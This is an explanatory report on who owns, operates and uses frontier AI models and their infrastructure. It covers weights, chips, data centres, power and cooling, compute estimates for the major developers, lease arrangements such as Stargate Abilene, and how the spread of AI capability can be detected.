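# Who owns and operates frontier AI and its infrastructure, and how its spread to others can be detected

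## What does a frontier AI system run on, and what does it mean to own or operate it?

A frontier AI system is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, together with the computers that train and run it. The best known are the large language models behind services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use these systems through chat windows or programming tools, but the computing takes place in data centres, on many thousands of specialised processors that together can draw as much electricity as a city. The model, the processors, the building and the power plant often have different owners, and a company that develops frontier AI may own little of the hardware it depends on.

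### The layers

The innermost layer is a file of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs are useful. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one ordinary disk. The developer would have to train the model again only if every copy disappeared. The weights are the only layer that someone else can take while the original holder still has it.

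To produce an answer, *AI chips* must multiply the weights with the user's input billions of times. These chips are processors specialised for such arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. They sit in servers beside ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, and the servers stand in racks. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin design draws 190 to 230 kilowatts. Without chips the system stops, but the weights remain and can run on other suitable chips elsewhere.

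The *data-centre building* houses the racks, supplies them with power and coolant, and keeps unauthorised people out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, counts buildings as one AI data centre if they run AI hardware, share a hardware owner or a facility operator, and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart. If a building becomes unusable, the owner can move the chips, but only to a site with enough power and cooling, and large sites take months or years to come online.

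*Power supply* is a chain of equipment. Electricity enters the campus from the grid or from a plant on the site, passes through transformers and batteries, and reaches the chips at less than one volt. Each conversion wastes some of it. Mughees and colleagues put the loss in the last step, on the circuit boards, at 8 to 12%. A data centre that loses the grid can keep its chips running on batteries and backup generators until those are exhausted. The grid operator PJM reported that on 22 July 2026 a line fault in Northern Virginia led data centres with a combined load of about 3,800 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) to disconnect and switch to backup generation. Batteries cover the seconds before such generators start. Designers often size the generators for the whole site, but Epoch AI finds that backup capacity sometimes falls far short of peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI data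 centres.

*Cooling* is the layer that leaves the least time to respond when it fails. Almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, and batteries can keep the servers running after the cooling plant has lost power. Wild (2026), in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, warns that equipment may then slow down or switch off within seconds, unless the pumps have battery power or the site stores chilled water. Wild works for an engineering consultancy that offers modelling of such failures. In the firm's study, a liquid-cooled system with a store of chilled water stayed within limits throughout the failure.

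Actual failures have lasted much longer than the seconds in the model. Buildings at a site in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI went offline for days in early 2026 after winter weather affected liquid-cooling equipment there, according to Insurance Journal (2026), which cites people familiar with the incident. When an Amazon data centre in Virginia overheated, engineers sent customers' traffic to other facilities and brought the affected hardware back only as they restored cooling, according to Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures*. An operator with spare capacity elsewhere can therefore keep much of its service running when it loses a building.

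### Training and inference

The chips do two kinds of work. *Training* produces the weights. The model makes predictions on example data, an algorithm measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. *Inference* is using the finished model to answer a request.

Training needs many chips because it involves so much arithmetic. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. An Nvidia H100, the chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 8-bit precision common in frontier training. At that rate, one H100 would take about 1,600 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and a hundred thousand would take about six days. Real runs would take longer because they don't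 sustain the theoretical peak.

The chips must also work in step. Each handles part of the job, then exchanges results with the others before the next round begins. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s. Mughees and colleagues describe how a training site's power draw can drop from nearly full to 20–25% within seconds while chips wait for one another or save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the unfinished weights. If training is interrupted, the developer loses only the work since the last checkpoint and can resume on the same chips or on others.

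The first constraint on inference is memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy of Llama 3 405B, at 810 gigabytes, needs at least eleven H100s, or six if the operator rounds each weight to a single byte. A service with millions of customers runs many copies, and its load rises and falls with the customers' day. Requests cannot wait as a training run can, so customers notice an outage immediately. But the operator can spread the copies over several sites.

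Training the model took 16,000 chips, but running one copy takes about a dozen, and that difference matters a good deal for who else could have it.

### Owner, operator and user

Several parties can usually call a data centre theirs. The *owner* of an asset holds title to it, the *operator* runs it day to day, and the *user* is the party whose AI work runs on it. These terms apply separately to each layer.

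Several companies can own and operate different parts of an AI system, as in this invented example. A developer, Alder, has trained a model and owns the weights, but it owns no hardware. It rents computing from a cloud company, Birch, which owns the chips and runs the servers. Birch stores copies of Alder's weights on its disks but has no title to them. A property firm, Cedar, owns the building and leases the hall to Birch, but Cedar's staff may never enter the server rooms. An energy company, Dogwood, supplies electricity from its gas plant next door, and a contractor, Elm, owns the chillers and pumps and sells cooling as a service. A newspaper would probably call the site "Alder's data centre", although Alder owns nothing there except the weights.

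Real arrangements are often similar to this. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe owns the data centre, Oracle fills it with servers, and OpenAI trains and deploys its products on them, according to Insurance Journal. Epoch AI's database lists Oracle as the "owner" at Abilene because it records who owns the chips, and Epoch AI warns that this party need not own or operate the facility. Ownership can also be divided. Epoch AI notes that a site's developer or outside investors may own part of the computing it attributes to a technology company, and that a wholly owned cluster may be collateral for a loan.

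The user is the hardest of the three for outsiders to identify. Epoch AI's database lists a chip owner for 86 of its 96 sites but a user for only 71, and it marks some of those entries as likely or speculative. Contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret. One site can serve several users, and a user may compete with the site's owner. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by the rival developer SpaceXAI.

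### Units, scale and cost

Chips differ widely in speed, so a bare count of them means little. The usual remedy is the *H100-equivalent*, which compares each chip's theoretical peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of the H100:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measure leaves out memory and the speed of the connections between chips, so two clusters with the same total can differ in what they can train.

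Size also has a measure in electricity. A *gigawatt* (GW) is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. *IT power* is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, including servers, storage and networks but not cooling. The ratio between the whole site and its computing equipment is the *power usage effectiveness*, or PUE:

PUE = total facility power ÷ IT power

Engineers usually calculate this ratio from energy use over a period, often a year; by that measure Google averaged 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI uses peak capacities instead, which gives a somewhat higher number because cooling uses the most power on hot days. It assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies) and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence for a site. At 1.4, Abilene's estimated 824 MW of IT power implies about 1,150 MW for the whole site, which fits the 1,200 MW in press reports.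 Comparing one site's IT power with another's total power can easily produce an error of a third.

The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of total capacity, compared with a peak demand of 11 GW for New York City. Epoch AI puts the sites' actual electricity consumption at 60–80% of capacity on average. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the estimate of a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so an estimate of 824 MW could well mean a true value of 600 or 1,100 MW. The section on unannounced data centres covers how analysts infer such numbers from images of cooling equipment.

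As a rule of thumb, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses this round figure, along with 1 MW for 1,000 and 100 kW for 100, a cluster that fits in a 12-metre container. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 13 MW for 10,000. Newer chips do more computation per watt, and Abilene's 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 MW come to about 8 MW for 10,000. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses different chips, needs nearly 13 MW for the same amount. The rule is good enough for late 2026 but will become outdated as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite a gain in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. If that held for three years, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about a quarter of the power. Abilene's advantage over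 the H100, a chip from 2022, is smaller than that rate would suggest.

Differences between chips also mean that the site with the most power may not have the most computing capacity. New Carlisle has the most IT power, at 1,037 MW, and has 818,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW but 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimates a site's cost at a flat rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. At that rate, a 10 MW site costs about $380 million and Abilene about $31 billion. Epoch AI applies the same rate to every site, whatever its chips or date, reasoning that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time. Actual prices vary with hardware, labour and tax terms. If cost per watt stays flat while performance per watt rises, the same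 computing power becomes cheaper each year, and more actors can afford it. The split also matters for ownership, because whoever buys the chips has usually paid for about two thirds of the site.

### What can spread

*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from the actor that first had it to others, by any route. It can involve three different things.

A developer may publish a model's weights for anyone to download, or a thief may copy them. The recipient then needs only enough chips to run the model, and the developer has no practical way to recall a copy from someone who wants to keep it.

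Another is the means to build a model: chips (bought or rented), data, methods and people who know how to use them. This route is slower and far more expensive, but the newcomer controls the resulting model from the start.

The last is access to a model that someone else runs, through an app or a programming interface. The customer gets the model's answers but not its weights, and the provider can close the account. Access can still help a customer build another model, because they can train it on the answers, a technique called *distillation*.

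Building a frontier AI system, buying access to one and stealing its weights leave evidence in different places, so the distinction matters for detection. Building at scale requires chip deliveries, construction and a large electricity supply, which outsiders can look for. Even then, they may learn only where the chips are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that an AI supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, since many are available remotely through cloud services. Buying access leaves accounts, payments and usage logs with the provider, but usually nothing at the customer's end that a satellite or a power company could detect. A theft of weights may leave traces in the victim's computer logs, if anywhere.

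Smaller sites also leave weaker physical traces. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody hides them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Training Llama 3 405B took more than 10,000 chips, but running a single copy takes about a dozen. A search for large sites might therefore find an actor that trains its own frontier model but miss one that runs a stolen copy on a few racks.

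## Which companies own the models and the chips?

Few companies have the money and hardware to train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the largest developers, all American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. The other three belong to groups that own huge numbers of chips but give only some of them to their AI labs. Models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not far behind in quality, but Epoch AI's figures for Chinese hardware cover the whole country rather than individual companies.

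### The developers and their legal owners

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of listed companies, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. SpaceXAI now belongs to a listed company too. It started in 2023 as a separate company, xAI, and was later bought by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

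OpenAI and Anthropic are *public-benefit corporations*. They can make profits for their shareholders, but their charters also commit them to a stated public purpose. This legal form does not determine who controls a company, and the two are controlled in different ways.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, but public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which elects four of the seven directors. The trust's five trustees have no financial interest in the company, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If fewer than three founders remain in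 their holding company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' share lapses. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Until then, he writes, the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Anthropic's suppliers own a large part of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported that the preliminary prospectus projected Amazon would hold 14.7% of the stock after the listing and Google 13.7%. At the offer price of $83 a share, each stake was worth more than $100 billion. Their shares generally carry no vote and usually become ordinary voting shares only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon and Google can sell their stakes but cannot use them to direct the company. At the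 listing, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC also bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale, a little over 2% of the company's value at the offer price. Each of the six designs AI chips, manufactures them or rents them out.

OpenAI has put off listing its shares until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. It began as a nonprofit, added a commercial arm with capped profits in 2019, and turned that arm into a public-benefit corporation without a cap in October 2025. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the corporation in that restructuring, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. The foundation also kept control of the corporation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of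 2025 the foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares.

Microsoft is OpenAI's oldest large supplier and owns part of the company. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and more than $13 billion in total, but its stake has been shrinking. The 2019 agreement also required OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud. That arrangement became strained when OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft could provide, and OpenAI now also rents from several of Microsoft's competitors.

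### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The total grew so fast that everyone else's holdings also more than doubled. Google owns the most, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that is its own TPUs. Meta owns about 2.3 million. The five companies' 71% share of a world total of around 20 million leaves about 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together.

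CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, is probably in sixth place with about 850,000. SpaceX had about 550,000 at the end of 2025.

Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they have bought, so Epoch AI starts from sales. It estimates how many chips of each type the makers have sold, mostly from the makers' revenue and average prices, and then estimates how many went to each buyer.

Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, and estimates of who owns them start with the company's own statements. Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, and in 2025 that share was generally about half. Financial analysts estimate how that half is split between customers. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Alphabet at 5.6%. Data centres brought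 in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's 19% of total revenue is about 21% of data-centre revenue.

Epoch AI then checks these shares against each company's capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment. This mainly changed the estimate for Meta. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending that year. This seemed wrong because Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

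A further correction is for price. Hyperscalers pay an estimated 5–10% less than other buyers, and therefore get more chips for each dollar than the average price implies. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of sales and *d* is their discount, Epoch AI multiplies their chip counts by:

correction = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With *h* at 50%, the result is between 1.03 and 1.06.

The owners of other chips are easier to identify. Epoch AI assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. It estimates SpaceX's and CoreWeave's chips from the capacity of their data centres. CoreWeave publishes its power capacity every quarter, so it is an unusually good test of the approach. Epoch AI's estimate of CoreWeave's chips implies about $4.9 billion of revenue in 2025 at typical rental prices, and the company reported $5.1 billion.

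None of the inputs is exact, so Epoch AI runs a simulation. Each run draws values for the uncertain quantities, such as the number of Nvidia chips sold and each buyer's share, from a plausible range. The published figure is the median of all the runs, and the 90% interval spans the 5th to the 95th percentile. For Google's TPUs, that interval is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

The combined share of the five hyperscalers is more reliable than the split among them. Nvidia reports its largest customers' combined purchases, but the split for 2025 is a judgement-based extrapolation of analysts' figures from 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI gives Amazon and Google equal shares of Nvidia's 2025 sales, about 9% each, but both were buying more of their own chips by then and may have cut back on Nvidia's by different amounts.

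The estimates also have blind spots that a simulation cannot fix:

- Epoch AI credits all of Colossus 2 to SpaceX's AI business, although outside investors own part of it.
- The figures count chips that the makers have delivered, often to a company that assembles servers. Weeks or months can pass before the final owner switches them on.
- Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's AI compute belongs to "other" owners without a full breakdown. Dozens of smaller neoclouds may hold most of it, and projects that national governments promote hold some.
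- Smuggled chips are a separate and very uncertain estimate, which the section on tracing chips takes up.
- A chip's owner can be two steps away from its user. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers.

### Who uses the chips

In September 2026 Epoch AI published its first full estimates of how much compute the five developers were using in December 2025. "Use" here means the chips available to a developer for research, training and inference, even when idle. The table shows these estimates alongside who owns each developer and its chips.

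| Developer | Legal owner | Main chip owners it relies on | Estimated use, December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public-benefit corporation, not yet listed; the OpenAI Foundation has control | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | Division of Alphabet, a listed company | Google | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | Listed public-benefit corporation; the founders hold 50.1% of the vote | Amazon, Google; since 2026 also SpaceX and CoreWeave | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
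| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Division of Meta, a listed company | Meta; some rented capacity | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed company | SpaceX; some rented capacity | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |
| Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance | Separate companies, some listed and some private | Chinese companies; foreign clouds for some | No estimate for single companies |

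The width of each interval depends on what the companies have disclosed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the reasoning for each. OpenAI has said that the power capacity of the data centres it uses grew from 0.2 to 0.6 GW during 2024 and had reached 1.9 GW when 2025 ended. To convert power into computing capacity, Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million from the power figures.

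The estimate for Anthropic has a weaker basis. It starts from an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, and OpenAI, as a competitor, may have had reason to understate it. Epoch AI multiplies a median of 1,377 MW by 865 H100-equivalents per MW, a blended figure for Amazon, Nvidia and Google chips, to reach 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's spending suggests a lower total. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's bill, although its estimated power capacity was about three quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it because Amazon's and Google's own chips tend to be cheaper.

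For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs the difficulty is to separate the lab from the rest of the company. Epoch AI starts from everything Google owns and works down:

4.98 million owned × 69% in operation × 46% for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves both outside customers and companies that use Google's own Gemini models. Estimates of DeepMind's share of each half are largely guesswork. For Meta, Epoch AI assumes that the lab gets a little over half of the chips in operation and that the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram use the rest, an estimate it calls "pretty rough".

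SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres, Colossus 1 and 2. Epoch AI's documentation gives a median of 635,000, slightly higher than the announcement's 615,000. The main open question is whether a second batch of chips at Colossus 2 was already running at the end of the year.

Another complication is that cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, which could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total. It counts the equivalent chips for Anthropic, roughly 10% of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them. The developer may not control such chips, in which case it could not switch them from serving customers to research. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from running OpenAI's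 models.

### The five developers' share of the world total

The medians for the five developers total 6.13 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million, but many of the newest were still in transit or awaiting installation. If chips typically take one quarter to go into service, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If the delay is two quarters, about 12 million were running, and the share rises to 51%.

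The second figure is probably a little too high, because a longer delay would also mean that fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips were running, and the estimates for their labs are based on that number. At the low end of Epoch AI's range for the proportion in operation, the five would have used about 5.6 million of 12 million, or 47%. About 40% is therefore a reasonable central figure. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five probably used less than half.

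Much of the remainder probably goes to smaller developers of language models, people running open-weight models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, video, biology and robotics. The companies with the largest frontier labs therefore held less than half of the world's AI chips, and having many chips does not by itself show that a company is a frontier developer.

OpenAI and Anthropic may come to use a larger share of the world's stock of compute. Together they used about 18% of it at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share will double in two and a half years. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending.

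### Why OpenAI and Anthropic rent

The most obvious reason to rent data centres is cost. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would have cost about $72 billion to build, and Anthropic's about $53 billion. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion. A company of that size could not easily have paid for its own data centres, but it could raise enough from investors to rent them. The owner of the data centres then carries the debt and the risk that the chips lose value.

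Renting was also the only way to get some hardware. Amazon's Trainium2 chips plausibly made up more than half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025. Most of them were at an Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic but owns. Google also kept its TPUs and rented them out, although Broadcom, which helps make them, planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

Cloud companies' investments have made renting easier still, because some of the money can come back to the investor as rent. Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the three months to September 2026, almost 11% of its revenue, according to Ámbito. Part of that was a share of OpenAI's revenue and part was payment for cloud services, but Microsoft has not disclosed the split. Hindustan Times describes similarly overlapping ties at Anthropic. Amazon and Google own shares in the company, supply its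 computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it.

Anthropic can now afford to own more. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, before its listing raised another $107 billion. But its obligations are much larger. The Tech Portal puts them at about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) attributes roughly $637 billion to contracts with named suppliers (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda).

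Even chips bought specifically for Anthropic may not belong to it. The finance newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. The newsletter pieced the arrangement together from four other companies' filings, which shows how hard it can be to establish who owns a particular chip.

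### Why SpaceX rents to its competitors

Until 2026 SpaceXAI was the exception among independent developers, because it owned most of the chips it used. Then SpaceX began to rent them out. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October, and the start-up Reflection AI took a smaller amount for $150 million a month. Together these contracts are worth about $28 billion a year.

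High prices may explain why SpaceX was willing to rent out its chips. If the 110,000 chips Google is renting are from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation, as Epoch AI presumes, they are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, and the rent is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. Customers on long contracts were paying around $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025. SpaceX's contracts may include services that a simple hourly price does not, but a gap this wide suggests a severe shortage, as does Google's decision to rent when it already owns more AI chips than any other company.

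SpaceX also had spare capacity because it was building so quickly. Its two Colossus sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by September 2026. Without Colossus 1, SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million, well above its estimated use at the end of 2025. The Google contract takes up about 280,000 more, but Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million by early 2027. If construction keeps pace, SpaceX can therefore earn money from its competitors while giving its own developers more capacity.

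### What is known about Chinese developers

The best-known Chinese developers have different kinds of owners. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a listed e-commerce and cloud group, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is privately held. Alibaba and ByteDance, like Google and Meta, have large businesses besides AI models that can use the same chips, so even a reliable count of their hardware would not show how much of it they use for frontier AI.

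Epoch AI provides no such count, since it puts all companies based in mainland China into one category. Together they owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million H100-equivalents. That is less than OpenAI alone was using. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of this computing power when measured by the chips' rated speed, which may differ from their performance in practice. The category describes where the buyers are based and does not mean that the Chinese government owns the chips.

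Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls. At the upper estimate, Chinese holdings would be about 13% of the world total instead of 5%, though the hyperscalers would still have a very large lead.

Chinese companies can also use chips without owning them or bringing them into China. They reportedly rent advanced American chips from cloud providers abroad, which US export rules still allowed in early 2026. ByteDance is one of Oracle's AI cloud customers. Epoch AI's ownership figures count rented chips under the cloud company, so neither the 5% nor the smuggling estimate includes them.

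## Who owns and runs the buildings, the power supply and the cooling?

The owner of AI chips often rents the hall that houses them, and the landlord may rent the land. Their contracts determine who may enter, alter or close a data centre. Most of these contracts are private, but SB Energy, a developer that builds for OpenAI, has had to publish some of its agreements because it filed to sell shares on the Nasdaq.

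### Four arrangements

A company that builds and runs its own site, as Amazon does in Indiana, doesn't need a landlord's consent to admit people, replace equipment or shut the building. The largest cloud companies can afford this, and Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* predicts that most of them will keep finding their own land and power. They also rent a great deal of space, and a Moody's report cited by Fortune (2026) put their commitments for data-centre leases that had not yet begun at $662 billion.

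The landlord in such a lease is usually a developer, such as Vantage or Crusoe, which finds land and power, constructs the building and rents it out for ten to twenty years. Traditionally, according to Observer, the developer put in some of its own money, banks lent the rest against the lease, and the tenant's rent paid off the loan. The loan's terms therefore depend heavily on how likely the tenant is to keep paying.

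Leases differ in how much the landlord supplies. In a *powered shell* the tenant gets a building with electricity and installs much of the equipment itself. In a *turnkey* data centre the landlord also provides the power and cooling equipment. SB Energy supplies everything up to and including the rack, and its customers bring the servers and chips, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing.

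Tenants usually control the server halls, while the landlord runs the shared power and cooling equipment and may enter the halls for repairs and emergencies. A tenant generally needs the landlord's consent for changes that affect the structure or the electrical load. One data-centre lease that Law Insider publishes has separate clauses for access control, the landlord's essential services and interruptions to them. A landlord cannot normally close a building to a tenant that keeps to its lease.

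A *neocloud* adds a further contract. It leases halls, fills them with chips and rents out the computing. The neocloud then decides who touches the hardware, and its customer may never set foot in the building. Two contracts give a rough idea of how the price changes when chips are included:

- A SoftBank affiliate will pay about $2.5 billion over 15 years for Cosmos, SB Energy's data centre in Austin, according to Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026). Cosmos has 50 MW of IT power, so the rent is about $3.3 million per megawatt a year.
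- Anthropic agreed to pay the London neocloud Nscale $45 billion over six years for 460 MW in West Virginia, or about $16 million per megawatt a year.

The second price is about five times the first, and most of the difference is probably the cost of chips. The comparison is rough because the Cosmos lease is also *triple-net*, meaning the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.

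In the fourth arrangement, a *special-purpose company* exists only to hold one asset, such as a building or a batch of chips, and the debt that paid for it. Lenders can usually claim that asset and its rent but not the parent company's other property. The law firm Milbank (2026) describes a bond issue of this general kind, which SB Energy used specifically to fund the building of Cosmos. The special-purpose company may have no staff, so the developer or a contractor runs the site for it. Lenders play little part in running the site, but their loan terms can restrict sales and major alterations, and after a default they may decide who gets the building next.

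The land can also have a separate owner. The energy company Fermi is developing a campus in Carson County, Texas, on 5,769 acres that its subsidiary rents, as Law Insider's *Ground Lease Agreement* shows.

### Stargate Abilene, layer by layer

Stargate is OpenAI's programme of very large data centres, which it announced in January 2025 with Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Its first site is in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe owns the site, Oracle equips it and OpenAI uses it.

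Lancium, an energy company, developed the campus and arranged its grid connection. In October 2024 Crusoe announced a joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure to build the first phase, so Crusoe shares ownership with them. Crusoe also planned about 360 MW of gas turbines on the site, mainly as backup. That is less than a third of the roughly 1,150 MW the campus would need at full load.

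| Layer | Party | What the parties have not made public |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Lancium, as developer of the campus | The terms on which Crusoe holds its plot |
| Building | Crusoe and its investment partners | Each partner's present share |
| Chips | Oracle | The full terms of its lease from Crusoe |
| User | OpenAI | Its rights if Oracle or Crusoe fails to perform |
| Grid connection | Lancium arranged it | The price of the electricity |
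| On-site gas turbines | Crusoe planned them | Who may order them to run, and when |
| Cooling | Crusoe, as part of the building | How Crusoe and Oracle divide repairs and losses |

OpenAI rents computing from Oracle, which rents the halls from Crusoe. The information missing from the right-hand column is more about who controls the buildings than who owns them. When winter weather took buildings offline in early 2026, for example, outsiders could learn who owned them but not who had to pay for the lost computing time.

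### Why OpenAI does not own its buildings

OpenAI tried to own some of its data centres. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which relies on reporting by The Information, describes how OpenAI staff toured the United States in 2025 looking for sites of 800 MW to 1.2 GW. Executives discussed turning Stargate into a separate company that would build data centres and lease them back to OpenAI. But lenders wanted much more from OpenAI than from an established tenant, so Oracle signed leases instead. The two companies agreed to develop 4.5 GW together and reportedly to share cost overruns and savings.

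OpenAI still hoped to build one site itself, in Milam County, Texas. SoftBank also wanted to develop and own the site, through its subsidiary SB Energy. SB Energy started in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and entered the data-centre business in 2025 by buying Studio 151, a construction and operations firm, according to Latitude Media. It had been planning a data centre in the county since at least June 2025, when The Real Deal's *SB Energy’s $3B data center bet wants tenants for tax breaks* (2025) reported that the project still had no tenant.

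After months of talks, the parties announced a compromise in January 2026. SB Energy builds, owns and operates the 1.2 GW site, and OpenAI controls the design, which according to Tom's Hardware includes how the chips are grouped and connected, the rack layout, the cooling and the power equipment. Those choices determine what hardware the building can hold, so OpenAI gets much of what an owner would want without borrowing for the building. However, it does not get the owner's right to sell the site or decide who uses it after the lease.

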